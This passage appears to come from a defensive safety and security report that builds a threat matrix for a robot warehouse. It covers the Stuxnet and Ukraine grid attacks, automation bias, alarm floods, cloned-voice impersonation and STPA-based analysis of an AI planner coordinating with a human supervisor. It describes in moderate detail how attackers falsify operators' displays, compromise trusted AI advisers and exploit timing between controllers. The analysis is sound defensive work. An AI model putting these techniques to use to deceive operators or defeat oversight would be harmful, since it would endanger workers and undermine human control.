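Denial and loss differ in how the operator recovers. MITRE's *Denial of View* and *Denial of Control* (2020) describe temporary interruptions. *Loss of View* (MITRE, 2020, since updated) describes a lasting loss that requires hands-on work at the equipment, such as a restart. In *Loss of Control* (MITRE, 2020), the process may run away and nobody can command it. For the warehouse, the distinction determines whether the supervisor needs a procedure for waiting safely or enough staff to go to each robot.

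Manipulation of view is often more dangerous than loss of view. A supervisor with a blank screen knows she can't see and can stop everything, but one who is shown false data may confidently do the wrong thing. MITRE's *Manipulation of View* (2020) warns that operators may issue commands that cause catastrophic failures, and it recommends checking the data through a separate communications channel. MITRE's *Manipulation of Control* (2020) recommends the same measure and adds that no standard method exists for detecting manipulation of control.

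### What operators could see at Natanz

Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, found from the malware's code that Stuxnet made two separate attacks on the centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Popular accounts often combine the two, describing operators watching a recording of normal readings while the centrifuges spun too fast.

The earlier attack closed valves, raising the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. It recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings and replayed them in a loop so that control-room screens would show normal conditions. The plant's control program and any software alarms received the same false readings. An automated check that used those readings would have been deceived along with the operators.

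The later attack, which dates from 2009, changed the speed of the rotors and did not replay any data. It raised the speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes. About a month later it slowed the rotors to 120 revolutions per minute and brought them back up, which took 50 minutes in all. Meanwhile it suspended the legitimate program, so the speeds in the controller's memory stopped updating. Any screen that read the speeds from that memory would have kept showing the old ones. Rotor speed is normally constant, so a frozen figure looks the same as a correct one.

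Langner worked from code and photographs of the plant, without operators' testimony, and he is unsure whether Natanz used the display software in question. The operators could probably see some of the damage. The rotor-speed attack left the plant's protection system running, which isolated failing centrifuges and showed them as grey dots on a screen. Such dots were common enough to appear in official press photographs in 2008. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) report in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than its usual breakages would explain, and they consider Stuxnet a possible cause. The operators may therefore have known that centrifuges were breaking without knowing why.

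Langner argues that staff could have heard 164 centrifuges slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their protective headsets, so their hearing might have served as an independent check. A modern plant could get a similar check from a vibration sensor with its own wiring and display. Showing the time of the last reading would be cheaper and would reveal an ordinary fault, but an attacker who has taken over the controller could forge the time as well.

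### What operators saw in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors. The operators could see what was happening but couldn't stop it. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), cursors at two of the companies moved by themselves and opened circuit breakers. Staff filmed a screen while their own mouse and keyboard had no effect. At the third company, the attackers sent commands from a rogue copy of the control program. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) describes moving cursors at all three, but the laboratory's account is more specific about the method used at each company.

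The attackers also obstructed the operators' response. Sobczak and Behr report that they changed passwords to keep staff out. When staff at one company disabled an administrator's account, the attackers switched to another. They overwrote the software in devices that carried commands to the substations, so the operators could no longer control the breakers remotely. They also flooded a call centre with calls. At 6 p.m. they cut the backup power to one control centre, and its operators lost their view of the grid as well.

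*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the electricity industry's information-sharing centre (E-ISAC) and the security training organisation SANS, concludes that the attackers caused the blackout by operating the control software directly. Malware only helped them get in and slowed the recovery. The attackers' commands were valid, so a scanner for malicious code would have found nothing in them. Remote connections to the control networks apparently required only a username and password, so a second login check might have helped.

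People restored the power in about six hours by travelling to the substations and working the breakers by hand. More than two months later, the companies were still running the substations manually. This is good evidence that people can be an effective defence, but the recovery depended on equipment that could be operated by hand and engineers who knew how to use it. A team that lists "manual operation" as a safeguard should check that it still has both.

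Idaho National Laboratory also identified 34 signs, such as suspicious e-mails and unusual logins, that staff would have been fairly likely to notice during the 575 days before the blackout. Such signs are easier to pick out in hindsight, because staff also see plenty of harmless oddities.

### Whether people correct the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), studies of older automation in settings such as aviation found that people overlooked problems the system failed to flag and acted on its incorrect advice. In the warehouse, an attacker could cause the first mistake by suppressing an alarm and the second by making the planner recommend an unsafe route.

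The same report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated material using suggestions labelled as AI-generated. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Annotation is very different from stopping a robot, but the finding about effort is easy to apply. If the supervisor can accept a route with one click but must fill in a form to reject it, she will probably reject fewer bad routes.

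Professionals may be less prone to automation bias than such experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Five of the nine used online crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found none used experts on tasks that matched their work. Where studies found bias in experts doing realistic tasks, it was much weaker. However, most of the nine also asked people to make predictions, which are harder to check, so expertise may not explain the whole difference.

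*What is Human in Judgment* (2026) compared people from the US Military Academy with the general public and found the military group less prone to automation bias. The paper suggests that training in decision-making and in AI can reduce the bias. But the academy also selects its students, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from training.

AI advisers have only recently reached control rooms. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first in a power-grid control room, which offers operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines. Having several plans at least lets the operator compare them. Sterz and colleagues cite research on a related method, in which software narrows the options to a set that very probably contains the right answer. People who chose from that set were more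 accurate on certain tasks. But an attacker who corrupted the software could remove the safe plan from the list, so operators also need an easy way to reject every option.

### Alarm floods

An attacker can overload an operator with alarms, whether true or false. Huang and Zhu call this informational denial of service, in which the attacker hides a real attack among many feints. If the operator needs 30 seconds to check each alarm, 120 false alarms an hour take up all her time, and every genuine alarm has to wait.

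Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, studied alarm handling with a simulator of a formaldehyde plant. They divided the 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, into four groups of 23. The first group had the basic alarm system. The second had a system that filtered out less important alarms, the third also had procedures on screen, and the fourth had an AI adviser as well. Each participant faced three faults. In the hardest, a flood of alarms accompanied a failure in the cooling system. For 18 minutes, while a colleague in the field repaired the fault, the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating or shutting down.

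This design is well suited to testing what an AI adviser adds, because the third and fourth groups differed only in whether they had one. It is less suited to measuring the harm from alarm floods, because the only scenario with a flood also had a different, harder fault. Amazu and colleagues also found that some behavioural measures from the simulator's logs helped predict how well people would respond. A plant could use such measures to notice a struggling operator without making her wear an eye tracker.

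These faults were accidental, but an attacker who knew how an alarm filter worked could flood the operator with alarms the filter lets through, or disguise the real attack as something it discards. The warehouse should therefore exempt a few alarms from filtering, such as "person in robot's path", and have robots stop if nobody answers one of these alarms in time.

### Cloned voices

The supervisor also acts on what people tell her. Hatami, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems*, warn that a cloned voice could impersonate an authorised operator and that a fake video could deceive someone watching a surveillance camera. Such fakes could also give a person convincing but false reasons to approve a dangerous action. Huang and Zhu add that people tend to obey authority and to act quickly when something seems urgent. An attacker could exploit both by phoning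 the supervisor in the site manager's voice and telling her to reopen an aisle at once.

The danger is plausible, but it is not known how often such a call would deceive a trained operator, so a team should give any estimate a low confidence rating. The team can still choose defences that don't require the supervisor to recognise a fake. She could call the manager back on a known number, or the company could apply its rule for signs to telephone calls, so that anyone could have robots stopped by phone but nobody could have an aisle reopened that way.

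Software that detects fakes can help if there is time to use it. Hatami and colleagues describe a method that checks a recording for traces of the mains electricity's frequency. The method needs 15 to 20 seconds of signal, which is far too slow for a protective relay on a four-millisecond cycle but fast enough to check an operator's spoken command. The researchers advise against letting any detector make safety decisions alone.

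### When a person is a good safeguard

Supporters of human oversight argue that operators notice errors that automated checks miss, and Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which they did. KINAITICS likewise relied on a person to review its security alerts. Critics reply that operators tend to approve whatever the system proposes. They also find it ironic that companies often install AI to outperform human experts and then appoint those experts to supervise it. Sterz and colleagues consider the evidence mixed, and the conditions of the job probably explain much of the disagreement.

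| Condition | Favours catching the error | Favours approving it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes to investigate | Seconds to respond |
| Information | An independent instrument | A screen that uses the system's own data |
| Workload | A manageable number of decisions | A flood of alarms, or so little to do that attention wanders |
| Effort | One action to stop or reject | A report to file after every override |
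| Experience | Training with deliberate errors | Years in which the system was always right |

Independent information is probably the most important of these when there is an attacker. Suppose, with invented figures, that an intruder makes the planner's map show an occupied aisle as empty ten times. If the supervisor's screen uses the same map, checking it will reveal none of these errors, however attentive she is or well trained in reading it. If she looks at the aisle itself and notices a person nine times out of ten, she misses only one.

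The better a system is, the less practice its operator gets at catching errors. Sterz and colleagues note that automation bias is especially likely with reliable systems, since it is rational for operators to attend to other things. Huang and Zhu cite similar findings for phishing, which deceives people more easily when it is rare. An attacker could exploit this by compromising an adviser that operators have learned to trust. It can help to include deliberate errors in training and to have operators reach their own judgement before they see the system's. Forming a judgement first takes time, so it suits decisions about opening aisles better than emergency stops.

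The supervisor's reaction time limits which collisions she can prevent. A robot travelling at two metres a second reaches an obstacle 12 metres away in six seconds. If she needs eight seconds to notice the danger, decide and press the button, she can't prevent the collision however well she does her job, so that row of the matrix needs the onboard brake. She could still prevent the next collision by closing the aisle.

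Most of these experiments tested ordinary mistakes, while an attacker can choose a busy moment and falsify the recommendation and the screen together. Success rates from the experiments are therefore likely to be too optimistic for a targeted attack. "Supervisor" is also too vague an entry for the safeguard column. The team should record what she would notice, which instrument would show it, what she could do and how long she would have. Two more rows for the specimen matrix follow this rule:

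| Row | Entry point | Controller misled | Physical effect | Attacker knowledge needed | Existing safeguard | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W8 | False alarms sent to the supervisor's console | Supervisor | She misses a genuine alarm and a robot drives towards a person | Medium / low | Onboard brake; she is too busy to count as a safeguard | Low |
| W9 | Telephone call in the site manager's cloned voice | Supervisor | She reopens an aisle to robots while somebody is working there | Low / low | She looks down the aisle before reopening it, with no time limit; onboard brake | Low |

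## Failures of coordination between human and AI controllers

In each of the nine rows of the specimen matrix, an attacker misleads a single controller. People can also get hurt when every controller acts sensibly on the information it has. Suppose the warehouse supervisor sees that an aisle is empty and opens it to a worker. The planner sends a robot into the same aisle before her message arrives, because its map still shows the aisle as closed to people. The supervisor was right about the aisle and the planner followed its rules, but their combined actions put the worker in danger.

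Leveson and Thomas describe several incidents of this kind. In one, a navy pilot on a planned test aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. The weapons software had a feature, which apparently nobody knew about, that substituted another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead. In another, a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Cars on ferries move with their engines off, so the device disabled them as designed, and ferry services in part of Washington State stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

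A table organised by component has no row for either incident, because the pilot, the missile software and the anti-theft device all did what they were supposed to do. Leveson and Thomas explain that studying parts separately works only if the parts operate independently, behave the same way alone as they do in the system, and have no feedback loops between them. The warehouse does not meet these conditions, because the planner's routes depend on which aisles the supervisor has opened, and she decides which to open partly by looking at where the robots are.

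### The four steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), described in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, is a four-step method that treats safety as a problem of control rather than component reliability.

The first step is to decide which losses to prevent and which hazards could lead to them. A loss is anything the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as an injury or a leak of private data. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. For example, it is a hazard for a robot to move in an aisle that has a person in it. Usually the person would be unharmed, but they would be hurt if they stepped out at the wrong moment. Brake failure is only one possible cause of a hazard, and Leveson and Thomas warn that analysts who start from causes tend to overlook the less obvious ones. Reversing a hazard gives a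 design rule, in this case that robots must not move in an aisle that has a person in it.

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back. It shows who has authority, whereas a data flow diagram shows where messages go. The University of York gives a simple example in which an operator hands a component to a collaborative robot for processing. In the warehouse, the planner directs the robots. The supervisor has authority over the planner and also, through her stop command, directly over the robots.

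The third step is to check each command for the four types of unsafe control action mentioned earlier. The table follows the list in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) and adds warehouse examples.

| Type of unsafe control action | Warehouse example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The supervisor does not stop a robot that is heading for a worker |
| Given | The planner sends a robot into an aisle where somebody is working |
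| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The supervisor opens an aisle before the last robot has left |
| Stopped too soon or applied for too long | The onboard program releases the brake while a person is still in front of the robot |

Each example includes the circumstances because, as *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) points out, no control action is unsafe in itself. Sending robots into aisles, for instance, is the planner's ordinary work. Kopeikin and colleagues therefore write every unsafe action as a sentence that names the controller, the type of unsafe action, the control action and the context. In one of their examples, an operator approves a plan for a drone fleet too late, when it no longer serves the mission.

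The fourth step is to work out how each unsafe action could happen. In the drone example, the fleet's software updates its plan so often that the operator is always reviewing a new version. Telling the operator to be more careful would make this worse. In other scenarios, a safe command doesn't take effect as it should, like the stop command in row W2.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because Leveson devised the method and their handbook refers readers to workshop presentations for details of the comparisons. A stronger reason to use STPA on the warehouse is that it puts people and software in the same diagram and can find scenarios in which nothing has broken.

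### From one controller to a team

An analyst can describe the collision in the aisle with ordinary STPA by writing "while the supervisor has it open to people" as the context of the planner's action. But the method checks one controller's action at a time and doesn't prompt the analyst to consider the other controller. *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024), Andrew Kopeikin's doctoral thesis at MIT, adds these prompts in an extension called STPA-Teaming.

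It describes the relationship between controllers along seven dimensions. The last column applies them to the supervisor and the planner.

| Dimension | Possible values | Supervisor and planner |
|---|---|---|
| Types of controller | Two people, a person and a machine, or two machines | A person and a machine |
| Hierarchy | Supervisory, peer or mixed | Mixed: she can stop robots but does not approve routes |
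| Intent | Cooperative, mixed or adversarial | Cooperative |
| Connectivity | Global, local or disconnected | Global while the network works |
| Information exchange | Messages, observation, or prediction alone | Messages, and what she sees of the floor |
| Roles | Prescribed, changing or ad hoc | Prescribed |
| Origins | Designed together or meeting in the field | Designed together, if one supplier made both the planner and her console |

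Kopeikin also identifies nine dynamics, which are things that happen between controllers as they work together. The warehouse examples are invented.

| Dynamic | Warehouse example |
|---|---|
| Cognitive alignment | The planner's map and the supervisor's mental picture agree on which aisles are open |
| Lateral coordination | Two robots settle which goes first at a junction |
| Mutually closing control loops | The supervisor tells the planner that a worker has left, which the planner cannot see for itself |
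| Shared authority | The supervisor and the planner can both stop a robot |
| Transfer of authority | The supervisor takes manual control of a stuck robot and later hands it back |
| Dynamic authority | The planner may open aisles by itself, but only at night |
| Dynamic hierarchy | During a fire, the evacuation system overrides the supervisor |
| Dynamic membership | A second supervisor joins for the busy season |
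| Dynamic connectivity | A robot loses its signal behind a metal rack |

Leveson and Thomas describe a 2012 accident in Moscow that illustrates a failure of cognitive alignment. A Tupolev airliner touched down softly in a crosswind and the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, so the software blocked the thrust reversers, as in the Learjet crash. The pilots expected the reversers to work as they always had and quickly applied high engine power. The aircraft sped up and hit a motorway embankment.

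Kopeikin and colleagues used the two lists to classify 101 interactions between controllers in aerospace systems. Interactions in systems not yet in service tended to involve more of the nine dynamics. In the 2025 NASA-led paper *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues caution that most of the examples came from literature about teaming and may not represent aerospace systems in general. The count still shows that engineers are designing for closer collaboration than most current safety analyses were built to handle.

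### Gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches

STPA-Teaming next searches for unsafe combinations of control actions. Kopeikin designed the search to expose four kinds of trouble with authority.

A gap occurs when no controller gives a needed command. For example, the supervisor may expect the planner to keep robots away from a spill that the planner has no record of. An overlap occurs when two controllers act where only one should, as when the supervisor manually reverses a robot while the planner sends it forward. A handover fails when one controller treats it as complete and the other does not. If the supervisor returns a robot to automatic control but the planner still lists it as manual, neither controls it.

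Neogi and colleagues define a mismatch as a case where one agent has the authority to do something and another is responsible for the outcome. For example, the planner chooses the routes, but the supervisor has to answer for an injury. The responsible person usually monitors the other controller to compensate, but monitoring is less reliable than it seems. Researchers at Penn State simulated a day of cookie deliveries in which five drones made 60 flights, and gave one drone a degraded battery. Neogi and colleagues report that no form of monitoring detected the problem perfectly. Accuracy depended on who had which information and when they checked, and monitoring added to everybody's workload. The simulation also suggested a reason why busy people drop checks first. Delaying other work has immediate consequences, while a missed check usually goes unnoticed as long as nothing is wrong. If a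 row relies on the supervisor's monitoring, the team should also record when she checks.

Giving each command a single owner prevents overlaps, but it can leave a gap if the owner is busy or cut off, and it removes people's freedom to improvise. Neogi and colleagues cite a study of major incidents in which pilots averted a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of these incidents, and in over 45% of those cases no checklist or set procedure covered the malfunction. The earlier rule for signs suggests a compromise. Any controller should be able to make the warehouse operate more cautiously by stopping a robot, but commands that bring people and robots closer together should need the agreement of both the supervisor and the planner.

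Kopeikin tested STPA-Teaming on a system in which crewed and uncrewed aircraft work together, and found causal factors that an earlier hazard analysis of the system had missed. Neogi and colleagues explain that this work focused on how a pilot and uncrewed aircraft share mission tasks. The result is encouraging but hard to interpret, because almost any second analysis will find something new, especially if the analyst invented the method, and the new causal factors may not be important. A better test would give two teams the same system and the same amount of time, with only one team using STPA-Teaming.

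At least one other analyst has used the method. Bishop applied it to laser links between aircraft, which need each aircraft to keep pointing at the other, in *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System* (2024). She found that poor coordination, as well as failed components, could break the link. Bishop and Kopeikin had the same thesis adviser, Leveson, so the study doesn't show how well the method would work for a team without expert help.

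### The cost of checking combinations

Checking combinations takes far more work than checking single actions. If three controllers have four actions each, an analyst using ordinary STPA checks 12 actions against four types of unsafe control action, which makes 48 checks. But each action may be given or withheld, so there are 2¹² = 4,096 combinations.

| Controllers with four actions each | Single-action checks | Combinations of given and withheld actions |
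|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 32 | 256 |
| 3 | 48 | 4,096 |
| 4 | 64 | 65,536 |

At one minute per combination, analysing three controllers would take about 68 hours, and analysing four would take more than six months of full-time work. These figures leave out timing. Even the smallest case that Kopeikin and colleagues show, with two controllers and two actions, has 16 combinations of given and withheld actions and another eight rows for the order in which actions start and end.

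STPA-Teaming reduces the number of combinations analysts must examine by limiting the analysis to one shared task (scoping) and grouping similar combinations so that analysts can discard or prioritise them together (abstraction). An algorithm automates part of the work.

Abstraction can greatly reduce the number of combinations an analyst has to check. In a simplified example, the three controllers can all give the same four commands, so there are 2¹² = 4,096 combinations of who gives which command. The analyst first treats the controllers as one team and asks only whether somebody gives each command, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Each command given could come from any one, any two or all three of the controllers, which is seven possibilities, so a team-level combination with k commands given stands for 7ᵏ detailed ones. If only two of the 16 look dangerous, one with a single command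 given and one with two, the analyst has 7 + 49 = 56 detailed combinations left to examine, for a total of 72 checks instead of 4,096.

Discarding combinations is safe only if they are harmless whoever gives the commands. At team level, "somebody sends the robot a route" looks harmless, but two controllers may send it different routes. Neogi and colleagues acknowledge that abstraction can hide unsafe combinations until an analyst refines it. They add that analysts currently rely on rules of thumb to discover new ways an unsafe combination could arise. The algorithm makes the search more orderly, but the results still depend partly on the analyst.

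### A combination table for the warehouse

The warehouse team can start with a single task, letting a worker into an aisle to repair a shelf. The two actions that matter most are the supervisor opening the aisle to people and the planner sending robots through it.

| Combination | Supervisor opens the aisle | Planner sends robots through | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | No | No | The aisle is empty and the shelf stays broken |
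| C2 | Yes | No | The worker repairs the shelf safely |
| C3 | No | Yes | Robots carry stock and the shelf stays broken |
| C4 | Yes | Yes | The worker may meet a moving robot |

C1 seems harmless, but if a worker were already lying injured in the aisle, leaving it closed to rescuers would be dangerous.

C4 needs a closer look because both actions will happen many times a day in every aisle. They are dangerous only if they overlap in time. If the aisle is open to people from O₁ to O₂ and in use by robots from R₁ to R₂, the two periods overlap when

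O₁ < R₂ and R₁ < O₂

The team therefore has to prevent the supervisor from opening the aisle before the last robot has left, and the planner from sending robots back before the last worker has left. The onboard brake may still prevent an injury in C4, but it is the only protection left.

A delayed message alone can put a worker and a robot in the same aisle. Suppose the supervisor opens an empty aisle to a worker, but an intruder has slowed the network, so her message takes nine seconds to reach the AI planner. Two seconds after she sends it, the planner, whose map is out of date, sends in a robot from the far end. At five seconds, the worker walks in. When the message arrives, the planner stops sending robots, but one is already in the aisle. Nobody has forged anything, and the records will show that both controllers followed their rules.

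False information can lead to the same combination. In W1, a forged message reports that the worker has left, so the planner sends robots back too early. In W3, the supervisor's screen shows a false picture, so she opens the aisle while a robot is still in it. An analyst who works through the matrix row by row would see three unrelated attacks on a message, a screen and a network.

Changing the order of events would prevent the delay from causing harm. The supervisor's console could first request the aisle from the planner. The planner would clear the robots and confirm, and a light at the entrance would let the worker in only after that confirmation. A slow network would then keep her waiting instead of putting her in danger. This wouldn't stop W1, because the forged message arrives after the aisle has opened. To stop W1, the planner would need to verify the message's sender, and a sensor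 at the entrance could count people in and out without relying on the planner's map or the supervisor's screen.

### Drone operators in Norway

Few researchers have looked for such failures among people doing real work. Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026) did so in *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, on a course that certifies military drone operators at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. They used STPA-Coordination, another extension of STPA, which goes back to Johnson's 2017 thesis. It examines nine elements that coordination depends on, including authority, communication, feedback, predictability and common understanding, whereas Kopeikin's method starts by combining actions.

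The course lasted five days, with a day and a half in the classroom, one day in a simulator and two and a half days of flying. Trainees took turns as mission operator, who assigns tasks and interprets what the drones find, and vehicle operator, who handles launches, landings and batteries. They managed up to three drones, which could avoid collisions and land by themselves, and used the same control screen in the simulator and in flight. The researchers collected voice recordings, system messages, observers' notes and records of the instructors' debriefings. They focused on two sessions on 1 February 2024. Strong gusts interrupted one, and the trainees completed the other in poor visibility under low cloud.

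They report three main problems. Trainees sometimes couldn't tell whether a message from a colleague was an order or a suggestion, particularly when swapping roles, and this delayed tasks. Automatic alerts such as "new detection" were useful but sometimes came so fast that trainees missed things, a milder form of the alarm floods described earlier. Although the drones' fallback procedures worked reliably when a link failed or a battery ran low, trainees were unsure which sensor the system would favour and whether a drone would continue its task. A single hazard often involved several of the nine elements.

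The trainees followed the syllabus and the operating guidelines in both sessions, but problems still arose, as the theory predicts. A review of individual mistakes would probably have missed these problems. Confusion during role changes is also useful to include in a threat matrix, because an attacker's false order would be more likely to succeed while two operators were swapping places.

The study provides limited evidence for the method. Stensrud and colleagues don't say how many people took part. They claim that STPA-Coordination is more complete than ad hoc methods could be, but they didn't compare it with any other method. They conclude that the resulting changes to design and training made operators more predictable and clarified who was in charge, but their results section presents these changes as proposals and includes no before-and-after measurements. They acknowledge that simulators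 lack the social pressure, bad conditions and real urgency of live operations, so good coordination in a simulator may not carry over to flight. The study also didn't include an attacker.

### Who could cause the combination

Leveson and Thomas argue that STPA, a safety method, also applies to security, and that drawing the control structure and identifying unsafe control actions are the same in both cases. A security engineer may object that safety analysis assumes nobody is trying to cause harm. Their position is reasonable up to a point, since a robot in an occupied aisle is equally dangerous whether a fault or an intruder put it there, but an attacker changes how likely the harmful combination is.

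Suppose, using invented figures, that the network delays one aisle-opening message in 1,000 by several seconds, and that a robot is about to enter the aisle in one case out of 20. The two coincide by chance once in 20,000 openings, and a safety team might reasonably accept that risk. An intruder who can delay every message raises the rate to one in 20. If he can also see the robots' schedule, he can time the delay to cause the overlap whenever he likes. An analyst who dismissed C4 because it rarely happens by chance would therefore miss the attack.

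After finding a harmful combination, the team therefore needs to ask who could cause it, which messages or screens that person would have to reach, and whether a single break-in would reach both controllers. STPA-Sec, a version of the method for security, includes questions of this kind. The team can also use Kopeikin's dimension of intent by changing the planner's entry from cooperative to adversarial. The new procedure for opening aisles then looks much weaker, because a planner under an intruder's control would confirm that an aisle was clear whether or not it was. Only the entrance sensor and the onboard brake would then protect the worker.

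An attacker could also abuse the fix by blocking the planner's confirmations, which could keep every aisle closed to people, including rescuers. The supervisor needs a way to send people in that doesn't depend on the planner, such as cutting power to all the robots first.

Starting from harmful combinations has a practical advantage over starting from attacks: the list of combinations changes only when the warehouse does, while attackers keep finding new techniques. But the analysis covers only the losses the team chose at the beginning. If the team listed only injuries, it would miss a burglar who studies the robots' camera images.

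The search gives the specimen matrix two more rows:

| Row | Entry point | Controller misled | Physical effect | Attacker knowledge needed | Existing safeguard | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W10 | Wireless network, where an intruder delays aisle-opening messages | Planner, whose map is out of date, and supervisor, who thinks it is sending robots elsewhere | A robot and a worker enter the same aisle | Low / low | Onboard brake | Low |
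| W11 | Message that returns a robot to automatic control, which an intruder blocks | Supervisor and planner, each of whom has the other in control | A robot stands across an exit and nobody moves it | Medium / low | None | Low |

Both rows break the earlier rule that each row should have one misled controller. Splitting W11 would produce one row in which the supervisor leaves a robot to the planner and another in which the planner leaves it to her, and neither would look like a threat. The team should also mark W1, W3 and W10 as causes of C4, so that anyone who proposes a new safeguard for the aisle can check it against all three.

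## Testing whether a matrix has missed attacks

The specimen matrix grew from five rows to eleven because each new way of examining the warehouse revealed attacks that earlier ones had missed. Another method would probably reveal more. A team cannot list every possible attack, but it can describe what a complete matrix would contain and estimate how much its own is missing.

A matrix is complete if it has a row for every way the assumed adversary could cause any of the chosen losses in the system as the team has modelled it. Completeness therefore depends on the model, the losses and the adversary. If the warehouse diagram leaves out the supplier's maintenance connection, the matrix can cover everything in the diagram and still miss an attack through that connection. If the list of losses includes only injuries, the matrix will omit the burglar who studies the robots' camera images.

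*Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) shows how much an attack's rating depends on the assumed adversary. Deliberately causing a fault in a car's electronics is rated very low if the analyst assumes the attacker is the first to try it, and medium to high if she assumes someone is repeating it. Two common scoring methods gave very low ratings to all seven physical attacks in the paper's example, so a company that acted only on risk values of 3 or more would have done nothing about any of them, even if its matrix listed them.

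The natural measure of completeness is recall, the share of real threats that the matrix includes, but nobody has a full list of real threats to calculate it from. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif et al., 2024) notes that there are no "perfect" threat models to test against. Experts' models are the usual substitute, but experts disagree and overlook threats too, so most tests compare a matrix with another incomplete list.

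### Starting from losses

STPA-Sec, the security version of STPA, starts from losses and follows the same steps up to the list of unsafe control actions. Analysts then ask which attacks could cause each action, and change the design to prevent that action. The reasoning, as Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) explain in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, is that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws and differ mainly in intent, so one fix may prevent both. For example, the light at the aisle entrance protects a worker when the network is slow, whether or not someone is slowing it on purpose.

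To look for gaps, the team can also sort the eleven rows by controller and type of unsafe control action, as in the grid below. W11 appears twice because neither controller moves the robot.

| Controller | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Too short or too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | W8, W11 | W9 | W2, W3 | – |
| Planner | W11 | W1, W5, W6, W7, W10 | – | – |
| Onboard program | W4 | – | – | – |

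Half of the cells are empty. Some of these combinations may be harmless, so an empty cell doesn't prove that the matrix has missed an attack, but the team should work out what would happen in each case. For example, the onboard program could brake when it shouldn't if somebody tricked the obstacle sensors into detecting an object that isn't there. When the robot brakes hard, a tall load could topple onto a worker. No earlier row covers this attack, so it becomes W12.

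*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) applies a similar check to security tests for language models. It arranges 507 kinds of attack, drawn from 932 papers, in a grid of targets and techniques. Six benchmarks left all 27 kinds of service disruption untested.

### What each starting point misses

Starting from losses works only if someone involved in the analysis knows what attackers can do. An analyst who had never heard of corrupted software updates could study the grid without realising that such an update might make the planner send robots into an occupied aisle. She could learn about this kind of attack from OWASP's lists, which include supply-chain risks. Merging the catalogues had already shown that updates to the planner need their own row, and none of the eleven rows covers them, so they become W13.

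*A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS* (2022) found a similar division on a ship. STPA-Sec uncovered more of the hazardous situations, but its main difficulty was finding the cyber threats behind them without relying too much on the analysts' experience. STRIDE produced good lists of computer threats but ignored the physical side. The paper suggests using STRIDE's threats as input to STPA-Sec. None of the three methods considered the attacker's skill, so a team would still need something like Sandia's scales.

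STPA-Sec's roots in safety also limit what it finds. According to *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020), critics object that it supports only security goals related to safety. The paper also describes Wei and Madnick's comparison of STPA-Sec with another method, CHASSIS, on wireless software updates for cars. STPA-Sec identified more hazards, but CHASSIS was better suited to following information from creation to deletion.

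Catalogues are good at recovering known threats. In an experiment by von der Assen and colleagues, four experts identified 44 threats to a healthcare platform. A search tool built on published catalogues contained 96 threats, including all 44. Seven people without security expertise used the tool, and four of them found every relevant threat in the experts' model. But the experts had compiled their list from industry reports and academic papers, so the comparison couldn't reveal an attack that nobody had published.

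A team should use both starting points, but should probably finish the list based on losses before opening a catalogue, because people who have just read a long list of familiar techniques may find it harder to think of anything else.

### A wargame with a drone swarm

In March 2026, Walsh and colleagues reported a test of STPA-Sec at the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. In their scenario, one operator supervises a swarm of drones that watches the perimeter of a military base. The operator tells an AI agent what she wants, and the agent turns her request into commands for the drones' flight control system. A computer-vision model examines the sensor data, and alerts go back to the operator.

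A blue team used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks on this design and choose defences. A red team had incomplete knowledge of the design, so it worked out what any such system would have to do: plan the mission, avoid obstacles, turn the plan into actions, keep each drone stable on its route, and recognise what to report. Blue's design included all five functions. Red then looked for unsafe control actions, favoured attacks that would work on many possible designs, and noted what it would need to learn through reconnaissance.

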